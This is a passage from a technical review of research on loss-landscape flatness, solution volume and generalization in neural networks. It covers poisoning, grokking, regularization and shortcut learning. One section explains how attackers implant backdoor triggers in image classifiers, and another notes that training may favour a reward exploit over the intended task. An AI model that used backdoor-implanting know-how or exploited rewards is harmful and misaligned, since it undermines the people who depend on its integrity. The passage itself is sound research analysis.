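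The method counts only points that a straight line from the solution can reach without leaving the low-loss region. As Fan and colleagues note, this always underestimates the size of the full region, which is often infinite. If the region curves, a straight line soon leaves it and misses the rest. How much it misses depends on the region's shape, which may differ between good and bad solutions. Huang and colleagues end by asking how volume should be defined, since rescaling can change the parameters without changing what the network computes.

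### Volume by behaviour

Scherlis and Belrose changed both the region and the sampling method. They define the region by behaviour instead of loss, and measure how far a changed network's outputs move with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p log(p/p′)

Here p and p′ are the probabilities that the original and the changed network give to each possible answer, and the sum runs over the answers. They average the result over a set of inputs and usually set the limit at 0.01. The divergence is zero for the original network, so networks with different training losses start equally far below the limit.

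To find more of the flat directions, they used importance sampling:

1. Draw a random direction u of length 1.
2. Multiply it by a matrix P to get a vector v that leans towards directions expected to be flat. P has a determinant of 1, so it does not change volumes.
3. Measure the distance r along v to the edge of the region.
4. Average (r/|v|)ⁿ instead of rⁿ, where |v| is the length of v. This corrects for sampling flat directions more often.

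For an ellipse with radii 10 and 0.1, if P stretches the first axis by 10 and shrinks the second to a tenth, every v ends on the edge of the ellipse. So r equals |v|, the ratio is always 1, and a single sample gives the correct area, π × 10 × 0.1 = π. Nobody knows the ideal P for a real network, but a poor choice is very unlikely to give an estimate that is far too high. Scherlis and Belrose could therefore compare candidates for P by checking which gave the largest volume.

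Basing P on the full Hessian hardly improved the estimate, which surprised the researchers, who had expected it to work well. The Hessian's diagonal entries alone worked much better. So did the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimizer keeps for each weight, which are available for large networks too.

The measured volume is weighted by the Gaussian distribution used for initialization, so it depends on where a solution lies as well as how wide it is. Poisoned training could therefore reduce the measured volume by moving the weights further from zero, even if the region stayed just as wide.

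Scherlis and Belrose applied the method to three networks, using inputs outside the training set:

| Network | Parameters | Task | Inputs for measuring behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network | 4,810 | Handwritten digits | 773 images |
| ConvNeXt Atto | 3.4 million | CIFAR-10 | 1,024 images |
| Pythia 31M | About 31 million | Predicting text | 20 passages (10,926 tokens) |

The estimated probability of randomly drawing a network that behaves like the language model Pythia is about 1 in 10^360,000,000. The small network was used mainly to compare choices of P, and Pythia to follow volume during training. Only the ConvNeXt experiments compare poisoned with ordinary training, so the evidence about bad solutions comes from one architecture and one dataset.

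The poisoned ConvNeXt had a smaller volume than the ordinary one, both with and without importance sampling. Without importance sampling, one direction out of 1,000 determined almost the whole estimate for the ordinary network, so the size of the gap was largely due to luck. The comparison with importance sampling is more trustworthy.

The poisoned network also had the smaller volume when Scherlis and Belrose measured behaviour on the clean training images, which is the closest they come to comparing the two networks at the same loss. Both networks give nearly all their probability to the correct label on those images, so the KL divergence almost equals the changed network's ordinary loss. The region of similar behaviour is therefore nearly the same as the region of low training loss.

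The result depends on how long the networks have trained. The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training, and its volume fell below the ordinary network's only after about 30,000 steps. At about the same time, its loss on new images and its loss on the poisoning set diverged sharply. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the extra term at first only slows learning, and that once the poisoned network starts to overfit, its volume falls below the ordinary network's.

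Volume also fell during ordinary training in both ConvNeXt and Pythia. A smaller volume therefore doesn't by itself indicate a bad solution, since volume shrinks as a network learns more of a useful rule. Scherlis and Belrose say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes, and they describe their results as broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis.

### A few wrong labels

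Fan and colleagues repeated the poisoning test on the swiss roll and extended it to MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained networks on 6,000 correctly labeled images from MNIST or 5,000 from CIFAR-10, and added different numbers of mislabeled images. They then measured volume using the loss on only the correctly labeled images, with the same cutoff of 0.1 and 500 random directions.

Poisoned solutions usually had much less volume than normal ones. Adding extra images equal to only about 3% of the training set noticeably reduced the volume. A solution's measured volume can therefore shrink even when it performs better on new data than the poisoned SVHN network, which was almost useless on such data.

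Fan and colleagues found exceptions to their heading "Poisoned Minima Are Always Smaller". With small amounts of poisoning on CIFAR-10, some combinations of starting weights and data gave poisoned solutions that were no smaller than the normal ones. The researchers attribute this to numerical error and low test accuracy. Low accuracy would reduce the difference between the two kinds of solution, because the normal one also gets many new images wrong.

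Some runs also gave exactly the same volume, probably because the researchers measured distance in steps that were too coarse. They used 50,000 loss measurements for 500 directions, or about 100 steps per direction. If the edge lies near the fiftieth step, the next step is 2% further out. In a network with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units, like their MNIST network, a 2% increase in distance changes the volume by about 2,000 orders of magnitude. Smaller differences in volume would not show up, and rounding could produce apparent differences of that size.

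### Badness or extra demands

The main objection to all these experiments is that poisoning not only makes a solution bad but also forces the network to satisfy many extra, arbitrary constraints, which could reduce the volume by themselves. Scherlis and Belrose interpret the negative logarithm of volume as the amount of information in a network. Under that interpretation, a poisoned network has less volume because it has to store additional wrong answers.

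If storing each wrong answer takes one bit, each one halves the volume, and about 33,000 would reduce it by 10,000 orders of magnitude. SVHN has up to 531,000 extra images that can be poisoned, so the amount of stored information could account for the whole reported gap.

The demands to be wrong elsewhere can affect the measured volume only indirectly, because the measured loss covers only the training examples. A change in the weights that erases every stored mistake doesn't raise this loss. Poisoning reduces the measured volume only if storing the mistakes also makes the answers on the training examples more sensitive to changes in the weights, as it does when wrongly labeled points push the boundary closer to those examples. A network that memorized the same training examples without having to be wrong elsewhere might have a boundary much farther from them. This is a more realistic way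 that a bad solution could avoid being sharp, and the poisoning experiments don't measure it.

A fair control would add the same number of requirements without making the network worse. Fan and colleagues come close to this by adding correctly labeled images, which also shrink the volume measured on the original training loss. But their plots suggest that a small number of wrong labels shrinks it more than the same number of correct ones, so the number of requirements can't be the whole explanation.

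This still doesn't show that generalizing badly by itself reduces volume. The network often needs no change to fit a correct label, because the rule it has already learned predicts that label. A wrong label contradicts the rule, so the network needs an exception with a tight boundary around it. The control can't separate the effect of being wrong on new data from the effect of storing exceptions. To do that, researchers would need a solution that follows a simple wrong rule and fits the training data equally well.

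The number of different bad solutions also matters. With ten classes, each poisoning image has nine wrong labels. If every combination of wrong labels had its own region, all about equally large, the bad solutions would have less total volume than the good one only if each memorized mistake reduced a region's volume by more than a factor of nine. We can't tell from the reported gap whether this happens without knowing the exact number of poisoning images. A smaller total volume would also protect against bad solutions only if training selected solutions by volume, and the experiments with small networks cast doubt on that.

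Training can also reach bad solutions when the final loss includes no wrong labels. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) describes networks that train first on random labels and then on the true ones, and end up fitting the ordinary training data but generalizing poorly. Adding a penalty on large weights and training on altered copies of the images lets SGD overcome the bad start and find good solutions.

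These networks would make a better test of the objection, because nothing in their final training requires them to be wrong. The test would still be imperfect, since their weights may retain some effects of the random labels. But the networks already show that SGD can settle in poorly generalizing solutions to correctly labeled data, so those solutions are not too sharp for it to reach. The kind of solution SGD finds depends partly on where training starts.

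### Networks with implanted triggers

To implant a backdoor, an attacker adds a trigger, such as a small pattern, to some training images and gives them a chosen label. The network then has to learn a simple extra rule, which is to give that label whenever the trigger appears. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (Karim, Al Arafat et al., 2024) reports that networks with implanted triggers are sharper than clean ones, and attributes this to having to learn two kinds of data at once. Across eight attacks on a CIFAR-10 network, the largest Hessian eigenvalue was between 514 and 718. For one attack, further training with a penalty on sharpness lowered the eigenvalue from 573.8 to 2.79 and cut the trigger's success rate from 100% to 1.86%. However, Karim and colleagues measured sharpness on triggered images with their true labels, which a backdoored network gets wrong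 by design. The backdoored network is therefore not at a minimum of that loss, and the two networks aren't being compared at the same loss. Part of the drop may reflect that the repaired network now classifies most of those images correctly. Karim and colleagues also tested an attacker who penalizes sharpness while implanting the trigger. With the strongest penalty, the trigger still worked on 76% of images, and accuracy on clean images fell only from 93.0% to 91.7%.

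## Flat solutions that fail and sharp solutions that generalize

The poisoning experiments compare an ordinary solution with one that researchers deliberately made worse, and the worse one is usually sharper. In other comparisons on the same training data, the worse solution is often flatter. Sharp solutions that generalize well show only that sharpness doesn't prove a solution bad. Flat solutions that generalize badly are a bigger problem for the argument about loopholes, because sharpness can't keep training away from them.

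### Weak correlations in trained networks

Rescaling can make an accurate network look arbitrarily sharp, so Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) tested normalized sharpness measures on ordinarily trained networks. According to Wen, Li and Ma's summary of the results in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (2023), sharpness may not correlate strongly with test accuracy across modern architectures and settings, partly because some sharp models generalize well. Fan and colleagues also cite Andriushchenko and colleagues for cases in which flatter networks did worse.

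Wen and colleagues then asked more narrowly whether the flattest solutions always generalize. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, defend flatness with a different measure, the relative flatness of the final layer. They object that many criticisms target measures that rescaling can change. This objection doesn't apply to Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose adaptive sharpness stays the same under rescaling. Han and colleagues leave open how the recent critiques apply to relative flatness.

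### Better solutions with less volume

Fan and colleagues varied only the amount of correctly labeled data and found flat solutions that fail to generalize. They trained one network on all 60,000 MNIST images and another on 60 of them. Both networks fit those 60 images, so both are solutions on the 60-image loss, and they measured the volume of each on that loss.

The network trained on 60 images had the larger volume, but it scored 67.5% on test images, compared with 97.7% for the other network. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on 50 images again had the larger volume and scored 19.7%, compared with 52.8% after training on the full dataset. Fan and colleagues saw the same ordering at every dataset size they tried on these two datasets, and also on SVHN and Fashion-MNIST.

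The longest sampled distance dominates such volume estimates, so Fan and colleagues also compared the distances themselves. On the 60-image loss, the shortest, average and longest distances were generally all greater for the network trained on 60 images.

The loss left after training could explain part of the gap. A network trained on 60,000 images may fit any particular 60 of them less tightly, so its loss on them has less room to rise before reaching the cutoff of 0.1. Fan and colleagues got the same ordering with a cutoff of 0.01, but they didn't match the two networks' starting losses.

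These results refute the claim that the flattest solution to a training set generalizes best. They don't refute the volume hypothesis as a claim about what training finds, since training on the small dataset did end at a solution with more volume. But in these cases the solution with more volume generalizes worse. A network that recognizes digits almost perfectly also fits the 60 images, but training on them finds a much cruder rule. Only additional data can rule out the cruder solution.

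Fan and colleagues describe the small-data solutions as non-generalizing. That description fits CIFAR-10 better than MNIST, where 67.5% accuracy is far above the 10% expected from guessing. They also warn against looking for sharp solutions on purpose. Since a few wrong labels reduce volume more than the same number of correct ones, they infer that most sharp solutions are bad and only a few are very good.

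### How volume falls as the dataset grows

Fan and colleagues also measured each network on the loss of its own training set. On the image datasets, the longest distance r_max to the edge of the low-loss region followed a power law in the number of training examples D:

r_max ∝ D^α, so V ∝ D^(αN)

Here N is the number of parameters and α is negative. For the fully connected MNIST network, α is −0.1835, so ten times as much data shortens the longest distance by about a third. The network has 235,146 parameters, so the same increase in data reduces the volume by about 43,000 orders of magnitude.

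| Network | α | Test accuracy, all data (%) | Test accuracy, 0.1% of data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | −0.1835 | 97.7 | 67.5 |
| MNIST, convolutional | −0.0853 | 99.1 | 70.5 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | −0.3394 | 52.8 | 19.7 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | −0.2339 | 75.5 | 23.0 |

Convolutional networks, which suit images better, lose less volume as the dataset grows. Fan and colleagues suggest that when a network suits its data, the loss on a small sample resembles the loss on the whole distribution, so adding examples changes the loss less.

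The law held over three orders of magnitude in dataset size, but α depends heavily on how one measures volume. For the same fully connected MNIST network, α becomes −0.2647 with a cutoff of 0.01 and −0.0863 without filter normalization. Removing filter normalization changes α by about as much as the difference in α between the two architectures.

Two other tasks did not follow this pattern: the swiss roll and modular arithmetic, in which results wrap around at 97 as hours wrap around at 12. With enough training data, the solution that training found sometimes had less volume than solutions from even larger datasets, and the power law no longer held. In those cases the solution with more volume was better, as the idea of flat minima predicts.

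Fan and colleagues reconcile this with the volume hypothesis by suggesting that there may be many more of the small solutions, but their evidence for that is indirect. The volumes differed about as much between random seeds as between dataset sizes, and on the swiss roll the choice of cutoff could change which solution looked larger. These exceptions are therefore weak evidence for either side.

### A memorizing network among the flattest solutions

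We can't tell from trained networks whether an even flatter solution would have generalized. Wen and colleagues settled this for a small task by proving how flat a solution can be. Each input is a list of d numbers, each either +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two, so the other numbers are irrelevant.

They measure sharpness by the trace of the Hessian. For a network f that fits all n examples exactly under squared error, the trace depends only on how strongly each output responds to the weights:

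trace(H) = (2/n) Σ ‖∇f(x_i)‖²

In a network with one hidden layer, only the rectifier units with a positive output contribute for a given input. Let A be the sum of the squared output weights of these active units, B the sum of their squared outputs, and x′ the input with an extra 1 for the bias, the constant that sets a unit's threshold. Then

‖∇f(x)‖² = A‖x′‖² + B ≥ 2‖x′‖√(AB) ≥ 2‖x′‖·|y|

The last step holds because the active units must together produce the label y. For d = 30, every x′ has length √31 and every label has size 1, so no solution can have a trace below 4√31, or about 22.3. The bound doesn't depend on which units respond to which examples, so both a lookup table and a rule can reach it.

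Wen and colleagues construct the lookup table as follows:

1. Give each training example its own hidden unit, and point the unit's weights in a direction along which that example lies further out than any other.
2. Set the bias so that the unit switches on just before that example and stays off for all the others.
3. Choose the output weight that gives the correct label, and balance it against the unit's own output so that the bound above becomes an equality.

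The theorem requires a bias in the first layer, at least as many hidden units as examples, and training inputs that are extreme points, meaning none is a weighted average of the others. Inputs made up of +1s and −1s always meet the last condition because they are corners of a cube. The theorem also extends to deeper networks.

On any input outside the training set, every unit stays off and the network outputs zero, which counts as an error. With 100 examples and d = 30, it gets all but 100 of about 1.07 billion possible inputs wrong.

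A companion result shows that a perfect network can be equally flat. It needs only four active hidden units, one for each combination of signs of the first two numbers. In this setting, low sharpness therefore neither guarantees good generalization nor rules it out.

The tie between the two networks depends on measuring perturbations in raw weights. A memorizing unit has to depend on all 30 numbers and needs a large bias to ignore inputs that almost match. If we scale each perturbation to the size of its weight, the trace is 8 for the four-unit network and at least 409 for a lookup table that ignores every unseen input. This scaling favors the four-unit network because most of its weights are zero. Scaling the weights unit by unit reduces the ratio of the traces from about 51 to about 8, but the lookup table is still sharper. The theorem refutes a guarantee based on raw sharpness, but a normalized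 measure might still separate the two networks.

### What SAM finds on the same task

Training might never find a flat memorizing solution, even if one exists. Wen and colleagues tested this by training two-layer networks on 100 examples with d = 30, using SAM on one example at a time. Two of their networks include a simplified normalization step. Batch normalization rescales each unit by its typical output across the training examples, while layer normalization rescales the outputs of all units for a single input.

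| Two-layer network | All the flattest solutions generalize | SAM generalizes |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| Biases in the first layer | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalization | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalization | No | Yes |

Without a bias, a hidden unit responds to roughly half of all possible inputs, so it can't single out one example. Wen and colleagues prove that all the flattest solutions of this network generalize if the number of examples grows somewhat faster than d. Their proof for batch normalization needs a stricter condition on the training set, but SAM generalized there even when the training set didn't meet that condition.

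With biases, favoring flatness made generalization worse. SAM reached a flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay but did much worse on new inputs, and its test performance declined after 4,000 passes through the data. Favoring flatness also hurt generalization with softplus, a smooth replacement for the rectifier, although Wen and colleagues have not proved that flat memorizing solutions exist in that case.

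The network with layer normalization has memorizing solutions as flat as its generalizing ones, but SAM still generalized almost perfectly. It did so even when Wen and colleagues limited the size of the first-layer weights, so that training couldn't lower sharpness simply by making them larger. They had expected SAM to fail wherever a flat memorizing solution exists. Something other than low sharpness must therefore have led SAM to the generalizing solutions.

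### One run that memorizes first and generalizes later

In the theorem and the small-data experiments, the good and bad solutions come from separate constructions or separate training runs. With grokking, a single run can produce both. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small datasets generated by a rule. In some cases, accuracy on new examples rose from chance to perfect long after the network had fitted the training data. Smaller datasets required more training before this happened.

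Fan and colleagues measured volume throughout such a run, using a network with one hidden layer trained on about a third of the modular arithmetic problems. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss hardly changed, but test accuracy rose greatly and volume shrank considerably. Volume declined steadily, starting while test accuracy was still flat. Runs with 30% and 31% of the problems gave the same result. Training an MNIST network for longer changed its volume only slightly, so long training alone doesn't explain the decline.

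In these runs, the memorizing solutions were larger and came first, which contradicts a simple account in which training wanders among many small memorizing solutions until it reaches a large generalizing one. Fan and colleagues suggest that the final network is simple without being flat. They cite earlier work showing that such networks use the cyclic structure of the problem and become easier to compress during grokking.

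Han and colleagues, however, found that generalization coincided with a flatter solution. They trained a two-layer transformer on half of the modular arithmetic problems for a million steps and measured its relative flatness, for which lower values mean flatter solutions. The value stayed high while the network memorized, then fell sharply at about the time it began to generalize.

To test whether flatness causes generalization, they also rewarded image networks for being sharp. On CIFAR-10, validation accuracy stayed around 60% with this reward, compared with about 78% for ordinary training. When they removed the reward after 200 passes through the training data, accuracy recovered, and relative flatness, which is lower for flatter solutions, fell from 2,210 to 1.91 by the end of training. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy was about 38% with the reward and 43% without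 it.

Han and colleagues conclude that relative flatness is necessary for generalization, but their experiment doesn't isolate flatness. A network can be sharp by this measure only while it is uncertain about its answers, so rewarding sharpness also discourages it from fitting its training data confidently. Han and colleagues acknowledge this conflict. The sharp network's 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is also six times what guessing would give, so it had still learned a useful rule.

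Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, use the local learning coefficient λ, the exponent that governs how volume shrinks as the loss tolerance ε goes to zero. A lower λ means more degeneracy, or more freedom to change the weights near a solution with little or no effect on the loss. They describe grokking as a move from a memorizing solution with a higher λ to a generalizing one with a lower λ, and report that estimates of λ from the training data track the onset of generalization.

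They also derive λ exactly for two-layer networks whose hidden units square their input. In the typical case, λ is half the number of independent ways in which the weights can change the function:

λ = K(d + p − 1)/2

K is the number of hidden units, d the number of inputs and p the number of outputs. For arithmetic modulo 97, d is 194 and p is 97, so each hidden unit adds 145 to λ. Under further conditions, only the units that a solution uses add to λ, so a rule that needs fewer units has a lower λ.

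When solutions are sampled by volume, a solution's probability falls by a factor of about n^λ, where n is the number of training examples. With 4,700 examples, using one fewer hidden unit makes a solution more probable by over 500 orders of magnitude, other things being equal. The formula is an approximation for large datasets, and it describes which solution sampling would favor. Cullen and colleagues separately address when gradient descent reaches that solution.

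### Why the grokking measurements disagree

| Work | Quantity | Weights covered | Result for the generalizing solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Volume with loss below 0.01 | All | Sharper |
| Han and colleagues | Relative flatness | Final layer | Flatter |
| Cullen and colleagues | Local learning coefficient | All | More degenerate |

Volume at a fixed tolerance and the learning coefficient can rank two solutions in opposite orders. Suppose that at tolerance ε, a memorizing solution has volume ε^10 and a generalizing one has volume 10^−10 · ε^6. The memorizing solution then has 100 times the volume of the generalizing one at a tolerance of 0.01, but only a hundredth of its volume at 0.001. A network could therefore move to a lower learning coefficient while its volume at 0.01 shrinks, in which case both findings would be correct.

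The remaining training loss probably affects relative flatness most. Han and colleagues prove that when the network's last hidden layer clusters neatly by class, an upper limit on relative flatness falls exponentially as the final weights grow. Larger final weights also make the network more confident and lower its training loss. If the loss drops when the network begins to generalize, relative flatness could drop with it, even if the geometry at equal loss doesn't change. Loss is less likely to explain Fan and colleagues' result, because their training loss barely moved and a lower loss would leave more room below the cutoff.

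Weight size may matter too. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) attributes grokking to a mismatch between training and test loss. Plotted against weight size, training loss is typically L-shaped and test loss U-shaped. A network can therefore fit its training data over a wide range of weight sizes but do well on new data only in part of that range. If its weights shrink by 10% and it still tolerates the same relative change, every absolute distance to the edge of the low-loss region also shrinks by 10%. This greatly reduces the region's volume, but a measure relative to weight size stays the same.

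The networks and datasets also differed. Fan and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on a third of the problems, while Han and colleagues trained a transformer on half of them. The study that compared grokking to the relaxation of glass found more volume for generalizing solutions, but it measured their combined volume. Many narrow generalizing solutions could add up to that total even if each has less local volume than a memorizing one. Measuring all these quantities on the same run, at matched training loss, would show which differences matter. Until then, we can't conclude from grokking that generalizing solutions are flatter in general.

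### Regularized networks that are sharper and more accurate

Regularization is any change to training meant to improve performance on new data. If flatness explained its benefits, regularized networks should be flatter than unregularized ones. Mason-Williams and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-18 with weight decay, SAM and data augmentation (random rotations and crops). They ran each method from the same ten sets of starting weights, with the images in the same order. The table gives averages for CIFAR-10, with training accuracy calculated from the reported test accuracy and train-test gap.

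| Training method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 72.0 | 0.032 | 34.6 |
| Weight decay | 100 | 72.1 | 0.065 | 59.8 |
| SAM | 100 | 79.4 | 0.107 | 75.1 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 100 | 80.2 | 0.127 | 88.8 |
| Augmentation | 99.0 | 88.6 | 3.940 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7 | 90.8 | 5.571 | 4,971 |

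The baseline was the flattest network by both measures and had the lowest test accuracy. The network trained with augmentation and SAM was the sharpest and the most accurate. It also scored 71.4% on corrupted images, compared with 58.6% for the baseline, and its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. Mason-Williams and colleagues argue that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned, and that a more tightly constrained function can be better.

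These results contradict the claim that a low value of relative flatness is necessary for good generalization. They are weaker evidence about which solution training reaches, because the augmented networks don't fully fit the training data. A network with 97.7% training accuracy misclassifies about 1,150 of the 50,000 images. Images that are misclassified or classified with low confidence raise both measures, so part of the large increase probably comes from poorer fit.

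The experiments with different SAM radii support this explanation. Raising the radius from 0.05 to 0.25 increased relative flatness from 75 to 4,876 and lowered training accuracy from 100% to about 93%. At a radius of 0.5, relative flatness was still 4,156, but the network reached only about 65% accuracy on the training data and 63% on the test data.

Among networks that fit all their training images, the results are mixed. Weight decay alone raised the relative flatness measure by over 70% without improving test accuracy. At the smallest SAM radius, 0.0025, the network was flatter and slightly more accurate (73.3%) than the baseline. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, SAM raised test accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% and lowered the Fisher–Rao norm from 0.479 to 0.427. But on CIFAR-10 at the standard radius of 0.05, SAM improved accuracy while roughly doubling the relative flatness measure.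 Differences in remaining loss may explain part of these changes.

### Comparisons that favor flatness

Flatness predicts generalization best when researchers keep the training set and architecture fixed and vary only the training method. Fan and colleagues found that SAM led to larger-volume minima and modestly better test accuracy than their usual optimizer on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and swiss roll. On MNIST, small batches also led to larger volumes and better accuracy than large batches. Larger volumes went with lower accuracy only when they compared networks trained on different amounts of data.

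Even with fixed data, the link between flatness and generalization is noisy. Fan and colleagues trained networks from 50 random starting points on the same MNIST images, once with 1,000 images and once with 11,000, and did the same on the swiss roll. How strongly a minimum's volume correlated with accuracy depended on the task and the size of the training set. They suggest that flatness matters most when a dataset is large enough to represent the full distribution but small enough that networks still differ in accuracy. Mason-Williams and colleagues add that pooling networks trained with different learning rates or batch sizes can reverse the trend found within each group.

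The theory behind relative flatness has a similar condition. Han and colleagues explain that flatness predicts generalization only if the network's representations of the training data are representative of those for new data, and if small changes to those representations don't change the correct label. Sixty digits probably don't represent MNIST well enough, which could explain why flat solutions trained on them did badly.

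The claim that survives is therefore that, among networks with the same architecture fitted equally well to the same representative data, solutions that are flatter by a normalized measure tend to do somewhat better on new data from the same source. Wen and colleagues' theorem shows that even under these conditions, lower raw sharpness doesn't guarantee better generalization. The duck pictures don't meet the condition of representative data because none of them shows a duck on land.

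## Solutions that rely on spurious cues

Random labels have to be memorized, but a network can follow a spurious cue, such as the water in the duck pictures, without memorizing anything. It therefore needs no tight boundaries around individual pictures and has no obvious reason to sit in a sharp minimum. If the cue is simpler than the intended rule, a preference for simple rules could lead training to the shortcut. The same preference could lead training to a reward exploit that is simpler than the intended task.

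### Networks that ignore the harder rule

Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, trained a network on images with two cues, each of which perfectly identified the class. One cue was whether pixels were scattered evenly, in the centre or in the corners. The other was the mix of plus signs and crosses among three symbols. After training, the network classified 96.2% of images correctly from the scatter alone but only 33.3% from the symbols alone, which is chance level.

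The network had enough capacity to learn the symbols, since the same architecture reached 100% accuracy when trained on them alone. But learning them took 849 passes through the data on average, compared with 95 for the scatter. Wolnitza and Dellen suggest that training settles in the minimum it reaches first.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an extreme case in which one simple feature and 249 complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. Scrambling all 249 complex features left the network's performance unchanged, while scrambling the simple one reduced performance to chance. Using all the features would have allowed a boundary further from the examples. A general preference for wide margins, which Huang and colleagues use to explain good generalization, would have favored that solution.

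Some of the theory attributes this preference to the speed of learning instead of volume. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, very wide networks learn the spurious feature faster early in training. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proves that simplicity bias also occurs when no straight boundary separates the classes. It also suggests that training to a very small loss may strengthen the bias.

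Which cue is simple also depends on the architecture. In an experiment from *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023), even digits had a white patch in the bottom left corner and odd digits had one in the bottom right. A fully connected network learned to use the patch's location and did badly when the patch moved, but a network that processes pieces of the image separately and then combines them was unaffected.

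### Four cues that predict the label equally well

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested whether networks prefer some cues over others when all of them predict the label equally well. They added four colours to DSprites, a dataset of simple shapes on a black background, to get about 2.9 million images. In their training set, colour, scale, shape and orientation always varied together, so every image in one class might show a small red square at the same angle.

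They then tested the networks on images that mixed the cues. If an image has the colour of class 3, the shape of class 2 and the scale of class 1, the network's answer shows which cue it follows. With three classes, a network that follows colour perfectly scores 100% when colour determines the correct answer and 33.3% when any other cue does.

Scimeca and colleagues trained a fully connected network, a ResNet20 and a vision transformer, each from ten random starting points. All three architectures followed colour almost perfectly. The fully connected network and the transformer ignored the other cues, while ResNet20 also used scale, shape and orientation to some extent, in that order. Without colour as a cue, the networks relied mainly on scale.

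### Flatness around the preferred cue

To compare the geometry, Scimeca and colleagues needed networks that followed the less popular cues. They trained ResNet20 on all combinations of the cues, with just one cue determining the labels. A network that has learned those labels also fits the original training set, where the cues agree. They measured every network's loss on that set, so this is a same-loss comparison.

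This comparison also comes close to the control that the poisoning experiments lack. Each network follows a regular rule and had the same amount of training data, so they don't differ in whether they memorized mistakes. The colour network is the bad solution if designers want the network to recognize shape.

In plots along two random directions, the loss around the colour network was flat and wide, while the orientation network sat in a narrower, steeper valley. Scimeca and colleagues also estimated average curvature by moving a small distance ε from each solution in 100 random directions:

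κ ≈ (average loss at distance ε − loss at the solution) / ε²

For small ε, this is proportional to the trace of the Hessian. The curvature around the orientation network rose quickly with distance. The researchers describe the other three networks only as smoother.

The evidence that colour solutions are flatter than shape solutions is largely visual and comes from one architecture. The curvature estimate uses raw weights, so rescaling them could change it. The orientation network may also have started with a higher loss, because Scimeca and colleagues could not get training error on the orientation labels below 1% with any network size they tried. Poorly fitted examples tend to increase curvature.

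In *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information*, Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022) trained a network to separate odd from even MNIST digits after adding a small white patch to every even digit in the training set. They plotted the loss along the straight line from the network's starting weights to its final weights. The loss was "surprisingly flat" around the final weights, whereas the final weights of a network trained without patches lay in a valley.

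The two networks learned from different images, so this comparison measures each on its own loss, and along only one direction in parameter space. It shows that the patch made the task easier, but not that the shortcut is flatter than the intended rule on the same data. Adnan and colleagues leave the relation between curvature and shortcuts to future work.

### Basins of attraction and connecting paths

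Scimeca and colleagues also measured basins of attraction directly, which few of the volume studies do. They moved the weights away from a solution, trained the network for 50 passes through the data, and checked which cue it followed. Networks that started far from the colour solution still returned to colour, while those that started further from the shape, scale or orientation solutions gradually shifted to colour as the distance grew. By this measure, colour had the widest basin, followed by shape, scale and orientation.

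The result shows that training from many starting points leads to solutions that rely on colour, but it doesn't independently explain the preference for colour. A large enough displacement amounts to a fresh start, and fresh starts lead to colour anyway. The order of preference also differs from ResNet20's, where scale came before shape.

In another experiment, they took pairs of solutions that relied on different cues and joined each pair with a path, curved by a single middle point, along which the training loss stayed near zero. The network must switch from one cue to the other somewhere along the path. If it uses one cue for more of the path, solutions that rely on that cue may be more abundant. On the path between the colour and orientation solutions, the network relied on colour until close to the orientation solution.

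The path shows that no barrier in the training loss separates the two kinds of solution. It is much weaker evidence about their volumes, because the length of a single curve is a poor measure of volume in hundreds of thousands of dimensions. The search for a low-loss path may also have favoured solutions that rely on colour, as ordinary training does.

### Counting the parameters each cue needs

Scimeca and colleagues explain these results by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. They cite a bound from earlier work on the probability that random parameters produce a function f:

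P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) is the function's complexity, and a and b are constants. The bound falls exponentially as complexity rises, which would make complex functions very rare. But it is only an upper limit, so a simple function can still be rare.

Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so Scimeca and colleagues used network size as a substitute. They varied the width of ResNet20 to find the smallest version with a training error below 1% for each cue. This took about 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for scale and 17,600 for shape, and even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. ResNet20's preferences among the cues follow the same order.

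The counts measure how hard a cue is for this kind of network, which may differ from how complex a program for detecting it would need to be. For example, a short program could probably measure the orientation of a square.

### A milder result on faces

The pattern was weaker on UTKFace, a dataset of about 33,000 photographs labeled by age, gender and ethnicity. Scimeca and colleagues again made the three cues vary together, this time with two classes. All the architectures relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. But no cue dominated completely, and the three together did not fully explain the accuracy, which suggests the networks also used an unlabeled cue.

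The geometry only partly matched these preferences. The ethnicity solution was slightly flatter than the age solution, and the basins had the same order as the preferences. But the gender solution had the steepest surroundings, even though the networks preferred gender to age. The networks also didn't settle clearly on any cue after 50 passes of retraining from displaced weights.

Scimeca and colleagues warn that networks may favor a socially harmful cue just because it is convenient, and that people will have to intervene. In their experiments on simple shapes and faces, nothing in the training data marks one cue as intended. A preference for simple solutions can therefore protect against spurious cues only if the intended rule is the simpler one.

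### When the cue has exceptions

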